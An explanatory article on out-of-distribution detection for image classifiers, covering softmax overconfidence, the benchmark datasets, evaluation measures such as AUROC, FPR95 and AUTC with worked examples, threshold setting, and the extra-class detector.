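# Out-of-distribution detection with an extra class, compared with Mahalanobis-distance and OpenMax detectors

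## What is out-of-distribution detection?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data. For an image classifier, these are usually pictures of things for which it has no class. If a network trained to tell cats from dogs receives a picture of a fox, a detector should flag it so that a person or another system can deal with it, but let pictures of cats and dogs through. Images that come from the training distribution and belong to one of the known classes are in-distribution (ID). In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) date the name to 2017. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (November 2026), Valdenegro-Toro describes OOD detection as unsolved and a general solution as far off.

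Most classifiers rely on what Valdenegro-Toro calls the closed-set assumption, that no classes exist besides those in the training data. This causes problems when a classifier receives an input from another class.

### Why a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar image

A neural network processes an image in layers. The activations of a hidden layer, usually the last one before the output, are its features, a list of numbers that summarises the image. A final linear layer turns the features into K further numbers, one per class, known as logits. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

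$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The K probabilities always add up to one, and the classifier picks the class with the largest. No output stands for "none of these". The closest substitute is a flat distribution, such as 10% for each of ten classes, but ordinary training does not encourage one. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, rewards a high probability for the correct class on images of the K classes and does not constrain the output for any other image.

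Softmax also magnifies small differences between logits. If nine of ten logits are 0 and the tenth is 3, the top class gets a probability of 69%. If the tenth is 5, the top class gets 94%. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so subtracting 5 from all ten leaves the 94% unchanged. An image that fits one class poorly and the other nine even worse can therefore receive the same probability as a clear example of that class.

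Classifiers can assign high probabilities to their predictions on inputs unlike their training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and its predicted class had an average probability of 91%. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its top probability averaged 95% on test images of those classes, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on smoothed noise.

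Hein and colleagues also proved that for a large family of networks the architecture causes the problem. ReLU networks, which set negative activations to zero, divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α, the scaled input eventually enters one region and never leaves it, because the regions are convex and finite in number. Each logit then changes at a constant rate as α increases. For almost every x, one class's logit has the highest rate, so its lead over the others grows without limit and the softmax probability of that class tends to 1.

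The theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values have a fixed range, so images cannot be scaled without limit. The same construction still works well enough in practice. For the CIFAR-10 network, scaling uniform noise by a median factor of about 8 raised confidence to 99.9%. When Hein and colleagues forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, the network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the resulting images.

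The theorem still applies when an extra class is added as one more linear output. Far from the data, one of the K+1 classes will take all the probability, but not necessarily the extra one. An ordinary extra class has to learn its behaviour from examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes a specially constructed extra class whose probability provably dominates those of the original classes as the input moves away from the data.

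### The simplest detector

An OOD detector reduces each input to a single number, the confidence score, and compares it with a threshold. Writers differ on the direction. If a higher score means "more likely OOD", the rule is

$$\text{flag } x \text{ as OOD if } s(x) \ge \lambda, \text{ otherwise accept it as ID,}$$

where λ is the threshold. A low λ catches more unfamiliar images and raises more false alarms on familiar ones, so its value depends on what each kind of mistake costs in the application.

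Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the negative of the largest softmax probability, so that low confidence counts as evidence of OOD. It requires no retraining or outliers, only the classifier's existing output. Later papers usually compare their methods against this maximum-softmax baseline.

This method can work even when the classifier is overconfident, because a detector needs only a difference in scores. A probability of 77% on noise is far too high as a measure of certainty, but it is still useful for detection if most familiar images get a higher one. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported an AUROC (the chance that a random OOD image gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID image) of 95% against photographs of scenes and 97% against Gaussian noise. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 91% and 88%.

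The baseline has a weakness that a better threshold cannot fix, because a low top probability can mean either that the image is unfamiliar or that it is a hard example of a known class. In the same experiments, the CIFAR-10 test images that the network misclassified had an average top probability of 80%, not far from the 72% for scenes. Valdenegro-Toro found a similar overlap when he tested a handwritten-digit model on pictures of clothing. The two groups separated well overall, with an AUROC of 0.97, but the model assigned high uncertainty to some malformed digits and classified some garments as digits with high confidence.

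### What counts as out-of-distribution

The field had no formal definition of OOD data for years, until Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the second version of a widely used benchmark. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if some region of the space of images and labels contains nearly all of the first distribution's probability and practically none of the second's. For example, a car is OOD for a classifier of animals because the pair "picture of a car, label car" has zero probability in the animal data.

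Researchers disagree about whether a known class in an unfamiliar form is OOD. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as ID because it is still a dog. Valdenegro-Toro counts dogs as OOD if they look very different from those in the training set, for instance because their breed is missing from it. A change of class is called semantic shift, and a change of appearance, such as a drawing instead of a photograph, is called covariate shift. Standard tests define OOD by class, but many of their OOD images also differ from the training data in appearance, so a detector that responds only to unfamiliar style can score well without recognising anything as a new class.

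Open-set recognition has almost the same goal as OOD detection, which is to classify images of known classes and reject the rest. In practice, the two fields differ in how they test methods. Open-set researchers typically split one dataset, for example by training on six classes of CIFAR-10 and using the other four as unknowns, whereas OOD researchers take unknowns from other datasets. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test and found that performance on one was strongly correlated with performance on the other. It is therefore reasonable to compare OpenMax, which comes from open-set recognition, with detectors from the OOD literature.

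OOD images also vary in how hard they are to detect. Near-OOD images closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD images hardly resemble it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues place CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the near group because both show specific objects, as CIFAR-10 does. They place digits, textures and scenes in the far group because these differ from CIFAR-10 in both meaning and low-level image statistics. In the original *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD datasets have only a semantic shift, and far-OOD datasets also have an obvious covariate shift. Neither criterion was workable for the much larger ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Near-OOD images are therefore harder by definition in the ImageNet grouping. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution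 Detection* (2026) still uses the CIFAR grouping.

For any detector with an extra class, it matters whether outliers are available during training or turn up only in use. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, call the first kind known and the second unknown. The known outliers are used for training, and a fair test uses only unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues require that known and unknown outliers share no categories. They admit that the first version of their benchmark broke this rule, which had "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem".

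The main disagreement about this approach is whether training on some outliers helps a network detect others. Valdenegro-Toro argues that a network with a separate "OOD" output will do well on the outliers it trained on but fail on different ones, because the set of possible outliers is endless. He recommends such training only where the outliers are well known in advance. Thulasidasan and colleagues agree that the space of unknown classes is potentially infinite, but say that, empirically, the training still helps with unfamiliar outliers. Both can be right, depending on how much the test images differ from the training outliers.

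### The datasets

Thulasidasan and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data and 100,000 pictures from Tiny Images as training outliers. Their OOD test images came from five other sources: SVHN, LSUN, Places365, Tiny ImageNet and Gaussian noise. Later benchmarks also use Textures for OOD test images.

- CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck.
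- CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, which form 20 broader groups. The two sets share no class, though some come close: Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, point to "pickup truck" in CIFAR-100 beside "automobile" and "truck" in CIFAR-10.
- SVHN shows digits from house numbers in street photographs, with about 26,000 test images.
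- LSUN shows ten types of scene, classrooms among them.
- Places365 also shows scenes, in 365 categories and with about 1.8 million training photographs. OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out 1,305 of its images because their content overlaps with the CIFAR classes.
- Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its images measure 64 × 64 pixels, and testers shrink them to match CIFAR. Zhang and colleagues exclude one older resized version of this set, and a similar one of LSUN, because visible artifacts make detection trivial.
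- Textures shows surface patterns without any particular object.
- Gaussian noise consists of synthetic images in which every pixel is an independent random draw. It tests whether a detector can reject an input with no content at all.
- Tiny Images, despite the name, has nothing to do with Tiny ImageNet. It contains 80 million pictures of 32 × 32 pixels that its makers collected by entering some 75,000 nouns into search engines.

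According to *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), many pictures in Tiny Images do not match their keywords, and CIFAR-10 began as an attempt to extract a small, cleanly labelled part of the collection. CIFAR-100 comes from the same collection. Using Tiny Images as a source of outliers for a CIFAR classifier therefore risks labelling familiar pictures as unfamiliar, so Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image that also appears in the CIFAR sets. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes how the creators of Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020, after Prabhu and Birhane reported racist and misogynistic slurs among its categories, and later benchmarks have had to use other sources of training outliers.

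### Three ways to get a score

Detectors differ mainly in how they produce their score. Wang and colleagues separate scoring rules, which work on an already-trained network, from methods that change the training. The extra-class detector is of the second type. It adds an output, K+1, to a classifier with K known classes, trains the classifier to assign outliers to that output, and uses the output's softmax probability as the score. This requires additional data and training, but it gives the model a dedicated class for images that fit none of the known ones.

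The Mahalanobis-distance detector summarises where the training images of each class lie in feature space. It then measures how far a new image is from the nearest class, adjusting for how widely the features spread in each direction. The detector can therefore treat an image as unfamiliar even when softmax assigns it to a class with near certainty.

OpenMax recalibrates the logits after training. For each class, it averages the activations of the training images and fits a statistical distribution to the largest distances from that average. When a new image is unusually far from the averages of the classes it resembles most, OpenMax lowers the logits of those classes and adds the amount it removed to the logit of an "unknown" class that was not used in training.

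## How is the separability of confidence scores measured?

A detector separates ID from OOD images well if their scores hardly overlap. Researchers run the detector on test images known to be ID or OOD and draw a histogram of the scores for each group. If a higher score means "more likely OOD", the OOD histogram should lie to the right. A threshold λ is a vertical line on the plot, and the detector flags every image whose score falls to the right of it. The line can be placed to avoid all errors only if the histograms do not overlap.

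### The ROC curve and AUROC

Suppose that OOD is the positive class, the one the detector is meant to find. The true positive rate (TPR) is then the share of OOD images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ID images that it flags:

$$\text{TPR}(\lambda) = P(s \ge \lambda \mid \text{OOD}), \qquad \text{FPR}(\lambda) = P(s \ge \lambda \mid \text{ID})$$

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. Ten images are enough to draw one by hand:

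- The five ID images have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90.
- The five OOD images have scores of 0.25, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95.

The detector gets one familiar image badly wrong: the ID image at 0.90 scores higher than four of the five OOD images. Lowering the threshold step by step gives these points on the curve:

| Threshold λ | OOD images flagged (TPR) | ID images flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
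| 1.00 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.95 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.90 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.80 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.70 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.55 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.20 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.05 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Each OOD image moves the curve up by a fifth, and each ID image moves it to the right by a fifth. AUROC is the area under the curve. The ID image at 0.90 adds a strip one fifth wide and one fifth high, because only one OOD image scores above it. The other four each add a strip of full height, so the total area is 1/25 + 20/25 = 21/25, or 84%.

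The same sum counts pairs. Five ID and five OOD images form 25 pairs, and the OOD image has the higher score in 21 of them. AUROC is therefore the probability that a random OOD image outscores a random ID image. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) includes ties in the definition, with half credit:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{OOD}} > S_{\text{ID}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(S_{\text{OOD}} = S_{\text{ID}})$$

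The best possible score is the likelihood ratio p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x), which compares how probable the image is under each distribution (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score achieves a higher TPR at any given FPR. In practice neither density is known, and p_OOD changes with the source of the unfamiliar images. An AUROC therefore describes a detector on a particular pair of datasets, and the same detector can do much worse on another pair.

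### FPR95 and the choice of positive class

AUROC covers all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Half of the area lies where the detector flags more than half of all familiar images. Most papers therefore also report the error rate at a single threshold, usually as FPR95, the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%.

The value depends on which class is positive. If it is OOD, the threshold must catch 95% of the OOD images, and FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector flags by mistake:

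$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{OOD positive}} = P(s \ge \lambda \mid \text{ID}), \quad \text{with } \lambda \text{ such that } P(s \ge \lambda \mid \text{OOD}) = 0.95$$

If ID is positive, the threshold must accept 95% of the ID images, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images that slip through:

$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{ID positive}} = P(s < \lambda \mid \text{OOD}), \quad \text{with } \lambda \text{ such that } P(s < \lambda \mid \text{ID}) = 0.95$$

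With only five images per class, reaching 95% means getting all five right. Detecting every OOD image requires a threshold of 0.25, which also flags one of the five ID images, so FPR95 is 20%. With the same detector and scores, keeping every ID image requires a threshold just above 0.90, which lets four of the five OOD images through, so FPR95 is 80%.

AUROC is 84% whether ID or OOD is the positive class. With ID as the positive class, AUROC measures how often the ID image in a pair has the lower score, which happens in the same 21 pairs.

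Some papers instead report the true negative rate (TNR) at 95% TPR, which is 100% minus FPR95. In the example, it is 80% when OOD is the positive class and 20% when ID is. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) treats OOD as positive and reports TPR at 5% FPR. This equals the TNR at 95% TPR with ID as positive, since both measure the share of OOD images caught when the detector keeps 95% of the ID images.

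Both conventions are common. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the Mahalanobis detector, treats ID as positive. Zhang and colleagues and Thulasidasan and colleagues treat OOD as positive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) reviewed the literature in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* and found papers using each convention, as well as some that did not state one. They listed the original OpenOOD among the papers that treat ID as positive, so the benchmark's stated convention changed between its two versions.

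The confusion has continued in later papers. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, names OOD as the positive class but measures FPR95 where the detector classifies 95% of the ID data correctly. Taken literally, that rate would always be 5%, so the reported figure is presumably the share of OOD images accepted. *GOLD* (2025) defines FPR95 in one direction and then in the other a few sentences later. These inconsistencies matter most when researchers copy figures from older papers into their own tables, as Thulasidasan and colleagues did for most of their comparisons.

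A threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images requires only ID data, so an engineer can set it before the detector is used. A threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar images requires a sample of those images, and it changes from one OOD dataset to the next. The ID-positive FPR95 is therefore closer to what a user of the detector would experience.

### Measures that depend on the mix of test images

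TPR and FPR are each computed within one class, so including ten copies of every ID image would not change them, or the AUROC, FPR95 and TNR at 95% TPR derived from them. It can change precision, the share of flagged images that are positive, because precision counts images from both classes.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over all thresholds. Recall is another name for TPR. If P_j and R_j are the precision and recall at the j-th distinct score, counted from the most positive-looking image, one common form is

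$$\text{AUPR} = \sum_j (R_j - R_{j-1})\, P_j$$

with R₀ = 0. In the example with OOD positive, recall rises by a fifth at each OOD image. The precision at those five points is 1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, which averages 81%. With ID positive, the ranking starts from the lowest score, the precisions are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5/9, and the average is 91%. Papers label the two versions AUPR-out and AUPR-in.

With ten copies of each ID image, AUPR-out falls from 81% to 40% and AUPR-in rises to 99%, while AUROC stays at 84%. The chance level also changes, because random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of positives. This makes some published values look better than they are. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and the larger SVHN test set as OOD data, random guessing would give an AUPR-out of about 72% and an AUPR-in of about 28%. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the maximum-softmax baseline reached an AUPR-out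 of 94% and an AUPR-in of 85%, so AUPR-in showed the larger improvement over chance despite being lower.

Thulasidasan and colleagues used equal numbers of ID and OOD images and did not report AUPR. *OpenMIBOOD* takes the harmonic mean of AUPR-in and AUPR-out, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* reports AUPR separately for each proportion of OOD data.

The dependence on the mix is useful if the test mix resembles the intended use. *GOLD* warns that AUROC can be overly optimistic when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose one image in a hundred is OOD and the example detector runs at a threshold of 0.25. It flags every OOD image and a fifth of the ID images, so only about one in twenty flagged images is OOD. The AUROC of 84% does not show this. However, the ratio in most benchmarks comes from the sizes of the public datasets, not from how often a deployed system will meet unfamiliar images.

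Detection accuracy is the share of correct decisions at the best possible threshold. Lee and colleagues assume that ID and OOD images are equally likely, which gives

$$\text{detection accuracy} = \max_\lambda \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,P(s < \lambda \mid \text{ID}) + P(s \ge \lambda \mid \text{OOD})\,\big]$$

In the example the best threshold is 0.25, where the detector handles four of five ID images and all five OOD images correctly, averaging 90%. Because this version weights the two groups equally, it doesn't depend on the ratio of ID to OOD images in the test set, as a plain count of correct decisions does. With ten copies of each ID image, the count is highest at a threshold of 0.95, where the detector gets 51 of 55 images right, or 93%, but misses four of the five OOD images. Both versions somewhat overstate accuracy, because finding the best threshold takes labelled OOD images from the test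 set.

| Measure | Example, OOD positive | Example, ID positive | Depends on the ID:OOD ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 84% | 84% | No |
| FPR95 | 20% | 80% | No |
| TNR at 95% TPR | 80% | 20% | No |
| AUPR | 81% | 91% | Yes |
| Detection accuracy | 90% | 90% | Only without equal weights |

### What AUROC leaves out

A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold that matters. Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with house-number images from SVHN as the out-of-distribution data. The maximum-softmax baseline had an AUROC of 90%, but at the threshold that kept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, it caught only 32% of the SVHN images. ODIN, which slightly alters the image and softens the softmax before taking the maximum, had an AUROC only seven points higher, at 97%, but caught 87% of the SVHN images.

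The choice of measure can also change which detector ranks best. In the supplement to *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2023), the same detector almost always ranked best on AUROC, AUPR and detection accuracy, but a different one often ranked best on TNR at 95% TPR. For one CIFAR-10 network tested on CIFAR-100, the maximum-softmax score and the free-energy score, which combines all the logits, both had a detection accuracy of 81.3%, but their TNRs were 35% and 46%, respectively.

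A detector can also get a high AUROC by picking up a difference between the two groups of inputs that has nothing to do with novelty. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, gives an example from a simulated moon landing. The test labelled the later part of each run as anomalous, although nothing had disturbed the run. One detector still had an AUROC of 81% because its score drifted over time. On actual anomalies, with normal and anomalous scores taken from the same moments, its AUROC was 54%, close to chance. Visible resizing artifacts in OOD image sets can raise AUROC in the same way.

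AUROC also doesn't depend on whether the classifier labels an image correctly. The ID image at 0.90 might be a truck that the network misclassifies as a ship. Flagging it would be helpful but would count as a false alarm. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty and found that the methods ranked very differently on OOD detection than on identifying avoidable prediction errors. A method that detects OOD images well may therefore not be good at detecting the classifier's errors.

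AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the ten scores in the example became 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10, in the same order, AUROC would still be 84%, and FPR95, AUPR and detection accuracy would not change either. These measures therefore don't reflect how far apart the ID and OOD scores are.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues consider this a serious omission. They simulated pairs of detectors whose ID and OOD scores didn't overlap, so every standard measure was perfect. In each pair, one detector had a wide gap between its two histograms, and the other's nearly touched. With the narrow gap, a small error in the threshold would cause many mistakes, and a threshold chosen on one set of images is rarely exactly right for another.

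### The area under the threshold curve

To measure the gap, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1, with OOD images at the high end. Both error rates are plotted against the threshold itself: the FPR, which falls as λ rises, and the false negative rate (FNR), the share of OOD images missed, which increases. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves:

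$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \text{FPR}(\lambda)\, d\lambda + \int_0^1 \text{FNR}(\lambda)\, d\lambda\right)$$

A lower AUTC is better. A detector that gives every ID image a score of 0 and every OOD image a score of 1 has an AUTC of 0, and one whose scores do not distinguish the two groups has an AUTC of 0.5. The value does not depend on the number of images or on which class is positive.

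The areas are easy to work out for the ten images. An ID image with a score of 0.20 counts as a false alarm for all thresholds from 0 to 0.20, so it adds its own score to the total. The area under the FPR curve is therefore the mean ID score, 0.28. By the same reasoning, the area under the FNR curve is one minus the mean OOD score, or 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. AUTC is their average, 0.315. In general,

$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - (\text{mean OOD score} - \text{mean ID score})\big]$$

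AUTC therefore depends only on the distance between the average ID score and the average OOD score. A detector that scores every ID image 0.50 and every OOD image 0.52 makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.51, yet its AUTC is 0.49, much worse than that of the example detector, which misplaces an ID image.

AUTC also depends on the scale of the scores, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. Squaring all ten scores keeps their order and therefore allows exactly the same decisions, but it raises AUTC from 0.315 to 0.349. This complicates comparing an extra class with a Mahalanobis detector, because a softmax probability already lies between 0 and 1, while a distance has no upper limit and its AUTC would depend on the choice of rescaling.

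Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried AUTC on two real CIFAR-10 detectors, ODIN and SNGP. SNGP is a network designed to preserve distances between inputs in its features. The last two columns show the share of OOD images missed at the threshold that kept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images.

| OOD images | AUROC, ODIN | AUROC, SNGP | AUTC, ODIN | AUTC, SNGP | Missed, ODIN | Missed, SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
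| Tiny ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.4% | 0.34 | 0.26 | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| LSUN | 97.9% | 99.1% | 0.35 | 0.16 | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| SVHN | 89.9% | 99.1% | 0.40 | 0.18 | 50.9% | 5.0% |

AUTC favours SNGP on all three datasets, but on Tiny ImageNet SNGP missed more than three times as many images as ODIN, and AUROC ranked the two correctly. AUTC was more useful for comparing datasets within a single detector, where the dataset with the highest AUTC was also the one where changing the threshold affected the miss rate most. The paper left open whether a wider gap makes a detector more reliable in general. Some later work uses AUTC, such as *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), which deals with arc welding, but AUROC remains the main measure.

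### Setting a threshold before the OOD images arrive

A deployed detector needs one threshold for everything it may encounter, usually chosen from ID data alone. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) treats detection as a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the image is ID. The p-value is the probability that an ID image would get a score at least as OOD-like as the one observed. Flagging images with a p-value of 5% or less produces false alarms on 5% of ID images.

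The p-value needs a small correction because it is estimated from a limited number of held-out ID images. If a new ID image comes from the same distribution as n held-out ones, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in their ranking, so the chance that it scores above all of them is 1/(n + 1). With the five ID images of the example, a threshold just above 0.90 therefore guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most about 17%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 5% takes at least 19 images. Conformal prediction is a general method built on this argument. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses it to set the threshold for a robot's safety filter.

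These guarantees cover only familiar inputs, so they do not limit how many OOD images the detector misses. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports that detectors in the OpenOOD benchmark, with CIFAR-10 as ID data, missed between 32% and 91% of OOD images when the threshold was set using ID data alone.

One alternative is to tune the threshold on a separate set of OOD images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used CIFAR-100 for this and set the threshold where the two error rates were equal. ODIN's miss rate on SVHN fell from 51% to 17%, but its false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 5% to almost 20%. The miss rate still varied between test sets, from 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet to 17% on SVHN. The researchers recommend applying one threshold to all the OOD test sets and never tuning it on those sets.

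Tuning a score on the same source of OOD images used for testing can inflate even measures that need no threshold. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted scores using OOD images, then tested them on other images from the same OOD dataset and on a dataset left out of the fitting. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, a linear score fitted to the features had an AUROC of 94.5% on the same dataset and 74.7% on the left-out one. A distance-based score that used no OOD data reached 80.8%. The fitted score had mostly learned to recognise a particular dataset. Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation set caused no such inflation. That is reassuring for detectors with one adjustable setting, but it does not show that a threshold chosen this way will transfer, because the constant was part of the score and AUROC does not depend on a threshold.

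Yamada and colleagues instead adjust the threshold during use. A person checks every image that the detector flags and a random sample of those it accepts. These checks give a running estimate of the share of OOD images missed. The system then flags as few images as it can while keeping that estimate, plus a margin for statistical error, below a chosen limit such as 5%. It also retrains the score once it has collected enough new OOD images. The limit on the miss rate is guaranteed as long as the kind of OOD images stays the same. If it changes, the miss rate can exceed the limit until the system has seen enough of the new images to adapt.

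## How does a classifier with an extra class detect outliers?

An extra-class detector turns OOD detection into ordinary classification. Thulasidasan and colleagues call theirs the deep abstaining classifier (DAC), because putting an image in the extra class means declining to name a known one. For a classifier with K known classes, the method has four steps:

1. Add one output to the final linear layer, so that the network produces K+1 logits.
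2. Collect training outliers and label every one of them K+1, whatever it shows.
3. Train the network on the known classes and the outliers together, with ordinary cross-entropy.
4. For a new image, apply softmax to all K+1 logits and flag the image as OOD if the probability of class K+1 reaches a threshold λ.

### The loss and the detector

The training minimises the sum of two averages, one over ID images x with their labels y and one over training outliers:

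$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{outliers}}\big[-\log p_{K+1}(x)\big]$$

The first term is small when familiar images get a high probability for the correct class, which leaves little for the extra one. The second is small when outliers get a high probability for class K+1. After training, the detector is

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (OOD)} & \text{if } p_{K+1}(x) \ge \lambda \\ 0 \text{ (ID)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

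Suppose that a network with three known classes gives an image the known logits 2, 1 and 0 and the extra logit 4. The probability of the extra class is

$$p_{K+1} = \frac{e^4}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0 + e^4} = \frac{54.6}{65.7} \approx 0.83$$

If the extra logit is 1 instead, the extra class's probability is 2.7/13.8, or about 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag the first image as an outlier and accept the second.

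If the second image were a training outlier, its loss would be −log 0.20, or about 1.63. The derivative of this cross-entropy loss with respect to each known logit is that class's probability, and with respect to the extra logit it is p_{K+1} − 1. Gradient descent therefore pushes the extra logit up with strength 0.80 and the three known logits down with strengths 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. Once the extra logit reaches 4, the loss has fallen to 0.19 and the upward push to 0.17.

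The same probability can be written as log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p_{K+1}}{1-p_{K+1}} = z_{K+1} - \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The last term is a smooth approximation to the largest logit among the known classes. For the logits 2, 1 and 0 it equals 2.41, so the extra class has more than half of the probability whenever its own logit exceeds 2.41.

A network that fitted its training data perfectly would output the true probability p_{K+1} that an image is an outlier. The odds p_{K+1}/(1 − p_{K+1}) would then equal the likelihood ratio p_out(x)/p_ID(x) times a constant, the ratio of outliers to familiar images in training. Because p_out describes the training outliers, this likelihood ratio is the best possible score for detecting them, but not necessarily for detecting other kinds of OOD images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that an added class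 works only when the OOD images are very similar to the training outliers.

Thulasidasan and colleagues stress that their loss has no weight to tune, but the number of outliers can act as one. If 50,000 CIFAR images and 100,000 outliers are simply pooled, the outliers count twice as much as the familiar images. Other papers set the weight of the outlier term by hand. *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) uses 5, and *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) uses 0.1. For the perfect network, a different weight would multiply every image's odds by the same constant, which shifts the right threshold but leaves AUROC unchanged. In a real network, changing the weight can also change the features.

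### Which number to threshold

The trained network offers at least three possible scores: the probability of the extra class, the logit of the extra class, and the largest probability among the known classes, where a low value counts as evidence of OOD. They can disagree, as four made-up images show:

| Image | Known logits | Extra logit | Extra-class probability | Largest known-class probability |
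|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| B | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| C | 8, 1, 0 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| D | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

Images A and C have the same extra logit, but C also fits a known class very well. The extra-class probability reflects this, unlike the logit alone. Thulasidasan and colleagues illustrate the DAC with a histogram of extra-class logits, in which ID and OOD images hardly overlap, but their detector uses the probability.

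Image D fits three known classes equally well. Its largest known-class probability is lower than B's, so D looks more OOD by that score, but the extra-class probability ranks B as more OOD. The maximum-softmax baseline has the same problem as the largest known-class probability. An extra class lets the network distinguish hard images of known classes from unfamiliar images.

The extra class does not fully separate OOD images from familiar ones. When Mohseni and colleagues set their CIFAR-100 detector to catch 95% of OOD images, it also flagged about 40% of the familiar ones. The classification error on the familiar images it accepted was roughly half the original 24%, because the detector had disproportionately flagged images that the classifier would have got wrong.

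Few studies compare scores directly. Vernekar and colleagues tried both probabilities on networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The extra-class probability was better except when only the digits 0 to 4 were known. They reported whichever score did best, which slightly inflates their results because a user would have to choose in advance. Mohseni and colleagues compared six scores computed from the extra outputs, some also using the known ones, and the choice hardly mattered for their network. AUROCs ranged from 97.7% to 97.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 87.7% to 88.4% for CIFAR-100.

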